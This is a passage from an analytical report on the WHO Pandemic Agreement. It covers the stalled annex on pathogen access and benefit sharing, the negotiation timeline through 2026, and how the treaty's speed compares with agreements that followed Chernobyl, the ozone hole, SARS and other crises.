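The treaty has no penalties. The parties would set up a body to help with implementation, but it must be "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations. A dispute would go to arbitration only if the governments involved agreed in writing. States may enter reservations to parts of the treaty that are not essential to its purpose, and may leave after two years by giving a year's notice.

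The agreement also would not give the WHO power over governments. Under Article 22, WHO staff, including the Director-General, have no authority to change national laws or policies or to require specific actions such as travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns. The early aims of reform that Dodwell listed had included more powers for the WHO and an oversight body able to enforce compliance. By 2025 the negotiators were more concerned with reassuring people who believed that the WHO was trying to take control of their countries.

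### Why no state can sign it yet

Under Article 31, the treaty opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted the annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). It then enters into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification or equivalent act of acceptance. If the European Union joins as an organisation, its acceptance is not counted in addition to those of its member states. For a state that joins later, the treaty takes effect 30 days after that state deposits its acceptance.

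One reason for waiting is that the annex will be part of the treaty, so a government that signed now would not know what it was promising about pathogens and vaccines. Another is that a new annex of this kind, if added after the treaty was in force, would bind only the parties that accepted it, and only after two thirds of the parties had done so. A government could then join the treaty for its provisions on prevention and surveillance but refuse to share vaccines. Adopting the annex first ties these commitments together and gives developing countries some leverage over rich ones that want better surveillance.

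The unsettled PABS annex also delays the rest of the agreement, including the subjects governments have agreed on since April 2025. The annex was due at the Assembly of May 2026. Buder (2026) reports in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that on 22 May the Assembly extended the talks to May 2027. If governments meet the new deadline, the treaty could open for signature a little over seven years after the PHEIC declaration.

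Ratification would then take more time. The 124 countries that voted for the treaty are more than twice the number required for it to take effect, but the vote in Geneva did not commit any of them to ratify it. Many will have to get the treaty through parliament, and some of the governments that supported it in 2025 may no longer be in office.

In a resolution published with the treaty, the World Health Assembly urges governments to apply the relevant provisions voluntarily if a pandemic emergency occurs before the treaty takes effect (WHO, 2025).

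### Historic achievement or cautionary tale

Supporters point out that governments agreed on a treaty at a very bad time for international cooperation. It was only the second treaty the Assembly had adopted under Article 19, after the tobacco convention of 2003. In *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025), a statement from PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas, Tedros called it "a victory for public health, science and multilateral action". He also said the world was already safer because of it, which was premature because the treaty did not yet bind anyone.

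Independent experts have also praised the agreement. In 2023, Dodwell quoted Nina Schwalbe, a public health researcher, complaining that complacency had replaced urgency. Schwalbe (2025), in *Pandemic treaty is a win for multilateralism and global health*, welcomes the agreed text as a powerful commitment. Amprou is more guarded, saying that the treaty is "not perfect" but that governments can build on it. Kavanagh calls its passage remarkable in the circumstances, but regrets that rich countries turned some key requirements into suggestions.

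The day after the agreement was adopted, the global health scholar Clare Wenham argued in Chatham House's *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (2025) that the text avoids binding commitments on all the most contested issues, namely fair access to medical products, lasting finance and accountability. She conservatively estimated that the negotiations cost more than $200 million. In her view, the policy window that was open when the talks began had since closed, as voters wanted to forget the pandemic and some governments had left the subject to their officials.

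Wenham worries about multilateralism because the treaty gives the WHO new work just as the organisation is losing money and its largest contributor. The WHO pushed hardest for the treaty, but would be damaged by it if the organisation can't do that work or the treaty never takes effect, because people may conclude that the WHO can't deliver on its biggest promises.

She is largely right about the text, but she slightly understates what developing countries won on vaccines, because the treaty already requires the annex to include binding contracts and a minimum donation of 10 per cent of production. She was also right to doubt the timetable. She wrote that many people expected the annex to take much longer than the planned year, and governments were still negotiating it in November 2026, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

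It is harder to say whether the treaty has weakened multilateralism, because that depends on what would have happened without it. If the talks had collapsed in April 2025, three months after the United States announced that it was leaving the WHO, the organization would probably have suffered more than it has from adopting a weak and unfinished treaty.

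## The unfinished annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines

Under the annex that is holding up the Pandemic Agreement, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers that used them would give back some of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The Global Health Centre (2022), a research institute in Geneva, called this "one of the most technically, legally and politically challenging issues" in dealing with pandemics. Governments still made the whole treaty wait for the annex, an arrangement that the Global Health Centre's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) describes as uncommon in international law.

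### What each side would give

Manufacturers need samples or genetic sequences of a pathogen to design vaccines and tests, and new diseases often appear in countries with no vaccine industry. Those countries have gained little from reporting them. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of governments barred travellers from southern Africa within days.

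Article 12 of the treaty puts sharing pathogens and sharing benefits "on an equal footing". The text, as published by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), sets terms for a pandemic emergency, the highest alert level under the amended health regulations. Each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its real-time production of vaccines, tests and treatments for the disease. It would donate at least 10 per cent of production and reserve the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices. The terms allow some flexibility for different kinds of manufacturer. The products would go to countries according to risk and need.

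Suppose a company makes 10 million doses of a new vaccine in the first month, 30 million in the second and 60 million in the third. At the target rate, the WHO would receive 2 million, 6 million and then 12 million. Of those 20 million doses, the company would donate at least 10 million and offer the others at an affordable price. It could sell the remaining 80 million to anyone.

The term "real-time" may matter as much as the 20 per cent figure, because the WHO would get part of each month's output from the start. COVAX ended up with almost 13 per cent of the COVID-19 vaccines distributed worldwide, not far below 20 per cent, but most of its doses came late.

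Judging by COVAX's 1.98 billion doses, the world total was a little over 15 billion. A fifth of that would be about 3 billion doses, at least half of them free. This is the maximum, because it assumes every manufacturer takes part and delivers. Article 12 doesn't require any company to join, and it leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to the annex. Until governments agree on that definition, nobody can say how much vaccine the 20 per cent would amount to.

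### The influenza framework of 2011

Governments have agreed on a similar exchange once before, for influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. Since the 1950s, countries had sent influenza samples to a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, and manufacturers used the network's viruses to make vaccines. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia, which had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending its samples. Its government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and doubted that Indonesians could get or afford it. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed sovereign rights over viruses found in the country.

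The World Health Assembly called for negotiations in May 2007 and adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. The H1N1 influenza pandemic began about halfway through those four years. Negotiators already had a forum and a draft, the new disease was exactly the kind they were discussing, and rich countries bought up most of the early vaccine, as poorer ones had feared. Agreement still took another two years. H1N1 turned out milder than expected, so it put less pressure on governments than COVID-19 did in 2020. It may have helped bring about the eventual deal, but it clearly didn't produce a quick one.

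The framework relies on two standard contracts. One applies automatically to laboratories in the WHO's network, and the other is for companies and institutes outside it that want virus samples. A vaccine manufacturer that signs the second contract must choose at least two commitments from a list that includes donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine, reserving at least 10 per cent at affordable prices, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The WHO can negotiate percentages between 5 and 20 to suit different companies. Manufacturers that use the network also pay a combined $28 million a year, about half its running costs.

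Article 12 takes its percentages and use of contracts from the framework, but a system for all pandemic pathogens can't simply copy it. The framework isn't a treaty, so it binds the companies that sign contracts but not the governments that host them. In a pandemic, a government could still stop a factory from exporting the WHO's share, as India stopped vaccine exports in 2021. No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so the contracts remain untested.

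The framework's contracts also cover only physical samples, not genetic sequences. This was a small gap in 2011, when vaccine makers still worked mainly from the virus itself. In January 2020, Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of a COVID-19 vaccine within days of the genome's publication, without a sample from China.

For pathogens other than influenza, countries can turn to the Nagoya Protocol, a biodiversity agreement that lets a government require its consent and a share of the benefits before anyone uses genetic resources from its territory. Piselli (2022), in *International Sharing of Pathogens and Genetic Sequence Data Under a Pandemic Treaty*, examines how a pandemic treaty would fit with the protocol and the influenza rules. Bargaining country by country would be slow in an outbreak, so Article 12 requires the annex to be consistent with the protocol's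 aims and sets the expectation that governments will stop applying national access rules that conflict with the new system once it is working.

### Contracts before access

In December 2025, according to Buder, more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts under which those given access to a pathogen would have enforceable duties from the outset. Most of these states belonged to the Africa Group or the Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 mostly developing countries that includes Brazil, China, India and Indonesia.

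Support for contracts was still broad nine months later. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that states from the Caribbean, the Eastern Mediterranean and South-East Asia all asked for them at the opening of the September round. Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, didn't want to depend on improvised negotiations during a pandemic. COVAX's history supports this argument, since Gavi had to agree on terms, including liability, for each donation while people waited for vaccine.

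Cullinan writes that the European Union opposes such contracts, and that its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised a "transactional approach" to the talks. Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, replied that it was not unusual to want to know what each side had promised.

The EU's objection is narrower than this exchange suggests, because its own proposal also includes legally binding contracts. Buder explains that the EU and other industrialised countries object to imposing the full requirements on every user from the earliest stage of research, whatever the purpose. They argue that this could slow research, burden small companies and drive users to get pathogens outside the system. These worries are reasonable for a university laboratory that may never sell anything, but less convincing for a large manufacturer close to selling a vaccine.

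The World Health Assembly narrowed the dispute in May 2026 by telling negotiators to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". A scheme based only on goodwill is therefore unlikely. Governments still have to decide whether the annex will contain complete standard contracts or only minimum requirements, with the WHO negotiating the rest with each manufacturer. A possible compromise is the influenza framework's menu, which fixes the choices in advance and leaves some numbers to negotiation. It would be useful only if the WHO signed up enough manufacturers before a pandemic.

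### Control over samples and data

*Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information* (Patnaik, 2026) identifies a country's control over its pathogen data as the central problem in designing the system. Article 12 of the treaty requires the system to address both "traceability measures and open access to data". These aims conflict, because if anyone can download a sequence anonymously, it is hard to know which company used it. Registering every user makes the data easier to trace but less open.

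Negotiators had two detailed proposals before them in July 2026. The Africa Group backed a "federated" model, and the EU and its developed-country allies backed a "hybrid" one (Cullinan, *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*, 2026). Developing countries had waited a long time to see the hybrid proposal. Health Policy Watch's *Developed Countries Propose Hybrid Model Ahead of Pandemic Agreement Talks* quotes Pakistan's negotiator, Adeel Mumtaz Khokhar, who said he had heard only rumours of it during two rounds of talks, until a negotiator from a developed country "took pity on us and presented it".

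| | Federated model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Main supporters | Africa Group | EU and other developed countries |
| Where samples and data stay | With the countries or regions that provide them | In existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
| How a manufacturer gets access | It accepts a data agreement with the national or regional centre and signs a benefit contract with the WHO | It follows whichever of three access options the provider has chosen |
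| Priority | Control by states and early duties for users | Compatibility with existing systems and wide participation |

The two models have much in common. In both, according to Buder, the WHO would coordinate a network of laboratories and recognise databases that met minimum standards, and users would accept binding terms. Each sample would get a permanent identifier that stayed attached to any sequence made from it, so that people could trace both to their origin. The hybrid model doesn't depend on one central store either. *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026), a set of slides on the proposal, stresses that the model would not force any country to share openly.

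The models differ on whether users must register and whether they can download raw data. A country that chose open access under the hybrid model would make its data easy for researchers to use but might let manufacturers avoid the duties that other countries wanted to impose. This is probably why the Africa Group wants one rule for everyone. Algeria, speaking for the group in November, said a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of countries that provide samples, according to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026).

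James Love, director of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, thinks both sides are looking for leverage in the wrong place. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) argues that withholding a pathogen gives countries little power over manufacturers, because several countries may have the same pathogen and those that share it don't do so exclusively. He adds that tracking each use of a sequence may be impossible in practice, and that restrictions could hinder the scientific collaboration that produces vaccines. Love would instead require companies to share benefits when a government authorises their product or when they sell it, regardless of where they got the sequence.

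Pakistan replied to the general point about other sources at the November meeting. It said that finding a pathogen somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that "countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back". This is a good argument about what motivates governments, but it doesn't resolve the problem of January 2020, when one research team published the genome and so made it available to every manufacturer in the world.

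Love is probably right that regulators have more power over manufacturers than databases do. But the most powerful regulators are in large, rich markets, and they would have to use that power on behalf of other countries, sometimes against domestic companies. The United States is outside the WHO. The proposal avoids a difficult technical problem but relies on political will that was missing in 2021.

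### Which pathogens, and which emergencies

Governments also disagree about which pathogens the system should cover. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports for the Third World Network that negotiators in the September round accepted using both a list of known pathogens and a risk assessment for new ones. They then disagreed over whether the definition should introduce these two groups with "including" or "comprised of". Most developed countries and a few developing ones wanted "including", which would leave room for other pathogens. Many developing countries wanted "comprised of" so that they would know exactly what they had to share.

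Countries also disagree about when a government should report a pathogen. Many, especially developed ones, want it to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The EU worries that a government might not report one because it posed no active risk. Others reply that scientists sometimes find new pathogens in remote animal populations, where they don't immediately threaten people, and that a country should assess the risk before reporting. There is some agreement on the order of steps, from identification and risk assessment to notification and then sharing through authorised institutions, but none on whether governments would be legally required to follow it.

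The most important question of scope may be what manufacturers must provide in emergencies that fall short of a pandemic. The 20 per cent target applies only once the Director-General determines that there is a pandemic emergency. For a lesser public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), Article 12 requires the annex to include provisions on benefits, with "options" for access to products, but sets no percentage.

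Ramakrishnan writes that some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that could cause a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) without committing to provide health products during one. A delegate from a developing country said that governments like theirs could not accept a duty to share while richer countries refused contracts and benefits at an early stage.

These smaller emergencies are much more common. Of the diseases for which the WHO has declared a PHEIC since 2009, only H1N1 influenza and COVID-19 caused pandemics in the ordinary sense. The others include Ebola, Zika, polio and mpox. The 20 per cent target would not have applied to the Ebola emergency of May 2026, because the Director-General decided it was not a pandemic emergency. For a country such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has had many Ebola outbreaks, the terms for smaller emergencies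 could be worth more than those for a pandemic.

### From the missed deadline to the latest round

When the Assembly adopted the treaty in May 2025, it passed a resolution (published by WHO) telling a new working group to meet by mid-July and submit the annex to the Assembly of May 2026. The group first met on 9 July 2025 (Health Policy Watch, *Next Phase of Pandemic Talks Resumes*). That left governments ten months to settle a subject that three and a half years of treaty talks had not resolved. The influenza framework, which was narrower, had taken four years.

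Negotiators expected to finish in March 2026. The EU's opening statement of 23 March, *Sixth meeting of the open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group* (2026), refers to "this final week of negotiations". The negotiators then added another session, which ended on 1 May with an agreement to ask for more time, according to the WHO (2026). On 22 May the Assembly extended the talks by a year. It also allowed for a special session as early as the end of 2026 if governments agreed sooner, but Buder found that people close to the talks thought this unlikely.

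The extension came five days after the WHO declared the Ebola emergency, but negotiators had already decided before the declaration to ask for more time, so the extension doesn't show that governments ignored a live emergency. The working group's September meeting is a better test, though still a weak one. Health workers were still fighting the outbreak then, and that meeting also ended without agreement. A regional epidemic puts less pressure on distant governments than COVID-19 did, so one can't infer much about how they would respond to another pandemic.

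Leaders also tried to apply pressure. On 15 June President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil and WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus published a joint letter to world leaders. Global Issues' *WHO and Brazil urge world leaders to finalise Pandemic Agreement* (2026) reports that the letter cited up to 20 million deaths and $13 trillion in lost output from COVID-19. In the autumn the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemics, in which heads of state and government welcomed the treaty and called on negotiators to finish the annex. The declaration creates no legal duty. UN members had adopted an earlier declaration on pandemics in 2023, and the treaty's negotiators missed their deadline in May 2024.

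| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | The working group meets for the first time |
| December 2025 | More than 80 states submit draft contracts |
| 1 May 2026 | Negotiators agree to ask for more time |
| 22 May 2026 | The Assembly extends the talks to May 2027 |
| 6–17 July 2026 | Seventh round, with the federated and hybrid models on the table |
| 14–18 September 2026 | Eighth round, on definitions and the steps for sharing |
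| 2–13 November 2026 | Ninth round, still without agreement |
| January to March 2027 | Three further rounds planned |
| May 2027 | New deadline |

Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who had co-chaired the last stage of the treaty talks, returned as co-chair for the November round. According to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), she called the discussions "remarkably constructive". Her Brazilian counterpart, Tovar da Silva Nunes, also reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to the same article. Governments had announced no agreement by early December.

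Such reports are weak evidence that a deal is near. The WHO had also announced "real progress" on 1 May, when negotiators were about to miss their deadline, and it said they had advanced the talks in July (WHO, 2026) and again in September (WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing*, 2026). Patnaik complains that the meetings are closed to the press, so outsiders can't easily check these claims. Ramakrishnan's account of the September text suggests why people might disagree about how much progress has been made. The officials running the talks had started highlighting passages in yellow to show that views were converging, even where square brackets around the same words showed that governments still disagreed.

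### Whether to take more time

Several delegations told Ramakrishnan in September that there was no reason to rush, because each element under discussion was fundamental. They have a case, since the founders of COVAX worked fast and left out any promise by rich countries to share scarce vaccine. An annex with little on contracts could fail in the same way. One that was too strict could slow the data sharing that every vaccine depends on, and researchers already share a good deal of data without a treaty.

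Amprou worries more about delay. She said on the podcast Global Health Matters, as Health Policy Watch reported in September, that too long a negotiation was "quite risky" because it would lose the diplomats and health experts who had been there from the beginning. She said of the treaty itself that a less ambitious text was better than none. In November, Tedros similarly told negotiators that they didn't need "a perfect system for all time" and should separate the essential from the merely desirable.

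Delay also harms both sides in the dispute over contracts, because it holds up the rest of the treaty. If a pandemic began now, the WHO would have vaccine contracts only for influenza.

How much governments can safely leave for later depends on the rules for changing the annex. Once the treaty is in force, an ordinary amendment will bind only the parties that accept it. Countries that benefit from a weak rule on who must sign a contract could therefore refuse an amendment to it, and the rule could last for many years. Scientific and technical annexes are easier to change, because the parties may use an opt-out rule with a six-month deadline for them.

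This suggests that negotiators could postpone some details, such as technical standards for databases and laboratories, without much risk. The same is true of the list of pathogens, which everyone expects to change as new ones appear. They would still have to settle which companies must sign contracts, at what stage, and what those companies owe in an emergency like the Ebola outbreak of 2026. The two sides were furthest apart on these points when the extension began, and more time will help only if governments use it to bargain over them.

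## How the pandemic record compares with other crises and treaties

Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after 42 months of negotiations. UN News' *Global health milestone* (2025) called this "a relatively short timeline" for a complex treaty. Devex's *Countries reach historic pandemic treaty deal after prolonged stalemate* noted that the talks were supposed to end in 2024. Both are right, but a deadline set during an emergency mostly reflects what governments hoped for. It is more useful to compare the pandemic agreements with what governments did after other crises, and with treaties that followed no sudden shock.

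The last column of the table counts months from the mandate, because treaties without a shock have no other clear starting date.

| Agreement | Trigger | Mandate | Adoption | Entry into force | Binding on states? | Months from mandate to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two conventions on nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | May 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 and 26 February 1987 | Yes | 4 |
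| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Chernobyl | September 1991 | 17 June 1994 | 24 October 1996 | Yes | 33 |
| Action Plan on Nuclear Safety | Fukushima, 11 March 2011 | June 2011 | 22 September 2011 | – | No | 3 |
| International Health Regulations of 2005 | SARS alert, 12 March 2003 | May 1995 | 23 May 2005 | 15 June 2007 | Yes, with an opt-out | 120 |
| WHO emergency fund | Ebola alarm, 8 August 2014 | January 2015 | May 2015 | – | No | 4 |
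| Montreal Protocol | Ozone hole, 16 May 1985 | March 1985 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | Yes | 30 |
| Basel III banking rules | Lehman Brothers' collapse, 15 September 2008 | November 2008 | December 2010 | Phased in from 2013 | Only through national law | 25 |
| Tobacco convention | None | May 1999 | 21 May 2003 | 27 February 2005 | Yes | 48 |
| Minamata Convention on mercury | None | February 2009 | 10 October 2013 | 16 August 2017 | Yes | 56 |
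| High-seas treaty | None | December 2017 | 19 June 2023 | 17 January 2026 | Yes | 66 |
| 2024 health amendments | COVID-19 alarm, 30 January 2020 | May 2022 | 1 June 2024 | 19 September 2025 | Yes, with an opt-out | 24 |
| Pandemic Agreement | COVID-19 alarm | 1 December 2021 | 20 May 2025 | None yet | Not yet | 42 |

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Chernobyl is the best case for the claim that crises speed up agreement. The Soviet government said nothing about the accident for two days, until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power plant. Five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear energy, adopted two conventions. One requires a state to warn others of an accident that could send radiation across a border. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties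 to this convention, including a few international organisations.

The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) needed the consent of only three states, and three consented on the day it opened for signature. This is partly why it took effect only a month after its adoption. The Pandemic Agreement needs sixty states. A treaty with a threshold as low as three can enter into force while binding very few states, so the date it took effect is weak evidence of how fast most governments accepted it.

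The other convention, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, requires states to tell the IAEA what experts, equipment and materials they have available. But when a country asks for help, each party decides whether it can provide any and on what terms. The Pandemic Agreement leaves a similar choice to governments that have bought scarce vaccines. So even after Chernobyl, governments did not quickly promise to share scarce goods.

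The negotiators also had existing text they could turn into treaty language. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985.

The harder question was how safely countries had to run their reactors. Governments adopted a binding convention on that in June 1994, more than eight years after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect in 1996. Measured by this convention, the response to Chernobyl took longer than the five years and four months between the COVID-19 alarm and the adoption of the Pandemic Agreement.

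The meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. This time governments agreed on a non-binding action plan, which the IAEA's 151 members endorsed unanimously in September (IAEA (2011)). Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) reports that the agency weakened its proposals over successive drafts. Some states wanted more binding global rules, while others wanted safety to remain a strictly national responsibility. The third draft encouraged countries to host international safety reviews but did not require it. Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan* reports that some governments complained the final plan did not go far enough. Switzerland later tried to strengthen the 1994 convention, but in 2015 its parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

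Governments responded to both Chernobyl and Fukushima within about half a year through the International Atomic Energy Agency, but reached very different results. One likely reason is that the duties to warn and to organise help already existed by 2011. That left the design and operation of reactors, where new rules could force owners to pay for expensive changes. Politics also differed, since in 1986 the Soviet government had an embarrassing silence to make up for and a new leader who was promising openness.

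### Negotiations that began before the shock

SARS and the ozone hole are also popular examples of a crisis producing an agreement, but in both cases governments had already started work.

The World Health Assembly called for a revision of the International Health Regulations (IHR) in May 1995 but still had no final text eight years later. SARS then spread from China to more than two dozen countries, and the Assembly adopted the new regulations 26 months after the WHO's global alert of March 2003. This is probably the clearest sign in the table that a shock can speed up a negotiation, because the same project moved much faster after the outbreak than before it. But WHO staff had spent those eight years preparing drafts, and some of the later speed may have come from their work.

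COVID-19 killed thousands of times as many people as SARS, which killed fewer than 800, but it did not lead to a faster revision of the International Health Regulations. The World Health Assembly took 52 months after the alarm to adopt the larger set of amendments in 2024, twice as long as it had taken after SARS.

The timing of the ozone agreements is even harder to reconcile with the idea that crises speed up agreement. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments adopted a framework convention in March 1985 and at the same conference asked for talks on a protocol to control CFCs, with 1987 as the target. British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, on the schedule they had set before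 they knew about the hole.

The discovery of the ozone hole may still have strengthened the Montreal Protocol or kept the talks from failing. But when governments agreed to cut CFCs, scientists had not yet established that these chemicals caused the hole. The case is better evidence that a shock can help a prepared negotiation than that it can start one.

### New work after Ebola and the financial crisis

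The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 killed more than 11,000 people. Afterwards, governments created a WHO emergency fund and later reorganised the agency's emergency work, but they did not negotiate a treaty.

Regulators moved fairly fast after the 2008 financial crisis. Two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the leaders of the G20 countries ordered reforms. They created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, in April 2009, and the Basel Committee of bank supervisors published the Basel III rules in December 2010. Unlike most quick agreements, the rules impose real costs, because they require banks to hold more capital against losses. But they have no legal force until a country writes them into its own law, and the committee did not finish the full package until 2017.

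*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), uses Chernobyl and the financial crisis to argue that lasting rules follow systemic failure more often than foresight, and that crises frequently produce "governance of some kind". The table fits the second claim, but almost any outcome would, since a fund, a plan or a new committee all count. The claim is therefore little help in predicting whether a crisis will lead to a binding treaty.

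### Treaties without a sudden shock

The tobacco convention is the closest match for the Pandemic Agreement, because the World Health Assembly adopted both under Article 19 of the WHO Constitution. The tobacco convention took 48 months from mandate to adoption, six more than the Pandemic Agreement, but tobacco negotiators spent the early part of that time on preparation. The tobacco convention was faster when measured from the first meeting of each negotiating body, taking 31 months compared with 39 for the Pandemic Agreement.

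The Minamata Convention on mercury took 56 months. It is named after the Japanese city where doctors identified mass mercury poisoning in 1956, so it does respond to a disaster, but one that happened more than half a century before the talks.

A crisis that puts one agreement on the agenda can delay others. Talks on the high-seas treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, took 66 months, partly because COVID-19 led the UN to postpone a March 2020 session by two years. Without that pause, they might have taken about 42 months, as long as the talks on the Pandemic Agreement, though delegates did some work online during the pause.

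By these figures, the Pandemic Agreement was a little faster than treaties negotiated without a shock. That advantage disappears when the unfinished annex is included. If governments meet their new deadline of May 2027, completing the text will have taken 65 months from the mandate, about as long as the high-seas treaty took, including its two-year interruption.

The 2024 amendments to the IHR look better, at 24 months, but they only revised existing rules.

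No sudden shock prompted the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. The Council, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the binding convention on 17 May 2024 after about two years of talks. In *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, Javadi calls it a commendable achievement but notes that it exempts national security systems and lets states avoid applying it to private companies. Leaving out what governments most wanted to protect therefore sped up the convention, much as it did the agreements on COVID-19.

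### What larger samples add

Three treaties are weak evidence of how long agreement normally takes, but political scientists have built larger samples. Gilligan and Simonelli's *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* presents data on 170 agreements, including how long each negotiation lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal. None of these facts shows whether a crisis came first, so someone would have to add that information case by case to test directly whether crises speed up agreement.

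Research shows why two negotiations of different lengths may not be comparable. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, study 88 regional trade agreements and find that talks last longer when more countries take part. By that standard, an agreement open to almost every state should be slow to negotiate. Subject matters too. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, finds that when an international organisation makes the first proposal, negotiations on security take longer, while those on other subjects go faster.

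Agreements also differ in how long they are meant to last. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) compares a random sample of agreements and finds that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. Governments bargain harder over terms that may bind them for decades. The G20's suspension of debt payments was temporary and took weeks to agree, while the Pandemic Agreement has no end date. This difference may explain part of the gap in speed between emergency measures and treaties.

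Ambition also slows negotiations. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) examines 198 trade negotiations since 1990. Democracies usually finish faster than autocracies, but they become reluctant when an agreement goes beyond their earlier commitments on 19 per cent or more of its provisions. Intellectual property is among the subjects that cause them most trouble, and it was also one of the last disputes in the pandemic talks. Health ministries had few earlier treaties to copy. Juliana Tenorio Quintero, a Colombian negotiator, told Health Policy Watch that the Pandemic Agreement was "like five agreements in one".

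Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists adoption and entry-into-force dates for about fifty treaties. For those not mainly about intellectual property, it gives a mean wait of 3.42 years between the two dates and a median of 1.86. The list gives 2009 instead of 1999 as the year the 1997 mine-ban treaty entered into force. Correcting this lowers the mean to about 2.9 years and the median only to 1.81.

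The Pandemic Agreement may take longer than that because it needs sixty acceptances, and none of the listed treaties needed more than fifty. The high-seas treaty also needed sixty and reached that number 27 months after adoption. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and ratification goes at the same pace, the agreement will take effect around September 2029, more than nine and a half years after the COVID-19 alarm.

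An opt-out rule can greatly shorten the time between an amendment's adoption and its taking effect. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, once required two thirds of the parties to its convention on safety at sea to accept an amendment before it took effect. None of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 gained enough acceptances. After the IMO switched to an opt-out rule, amendments generally took effect in 18 to 24 months (IMO's *Conventions*). The 2024 health amendments, which were also subject to an opt-out rule, took effect less than sixteen months after adoption. The maritime record suggests that this speed was due more to the rule than to any sense of emergency.

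Old averages may also be a poor guide to the 2020s. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new arms-control agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. New health and environmental treaties have not stopped in the same way, as the table shows, but governments negotiated the Pandemic Agreement in a harder decade than the tobacco convention. The similar negotiating times, four years for the tobacco convention (2003) and three and a half for the Pandemic Agreement (2025), may therefore reflect different degrees of urgency.

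### Why the famous cases mislead

People remember Chernobyl and the ozone hole partly because treaties followed. ODI, a British research institute, openly chose successful cases when it studied how to design new agreements, looking back to "successful international agreements such as the Montreal Protocol". Studying successes is a sensible way to learn what a good agreement contains, but it cannot show how often crises lead to agreements, because it leaves out crises that produced none.

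Other famous cases give the opposite impression. Armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915. Governments banned their use in 1925 but did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1993. Proposals for international control of nuclear weapons appeared within a year of their first use in 1945, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty came only in 1968. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination problems, collects these dates but warns that they are a weak guide to AI, where rules might have to come before the first harmful use.

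A fairer sample includes crises whether or not an agreement followed. For health, the WHO's emergency declarations provide such a sample, because officials make them before anyone knows how governments will respond. From 2009 until COVID-19, the WHO declared five emergencies, for H1N1 influenza, polio, Zika and two Ebola epidemics. None led to a new binding global agreement within two years. The sample is small, and most of these outbreaks did far less damage than COVID-19, but it gives much less reason than Chernobyl does to expect a crisis to produce an agreement.

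Samples of treaties leave out negotiations that failed. Konken and Lee (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations*, count attempts by the United States and Canada to conclude economic treaties. Of 64 attempts at trade agreements, 33 failed, as did 39 of 124 attempts at investment treaties. The failed talks lasted 1,137 months in total. Averages based on finished treaties therefore make agreement look quicker and more certain than it is.

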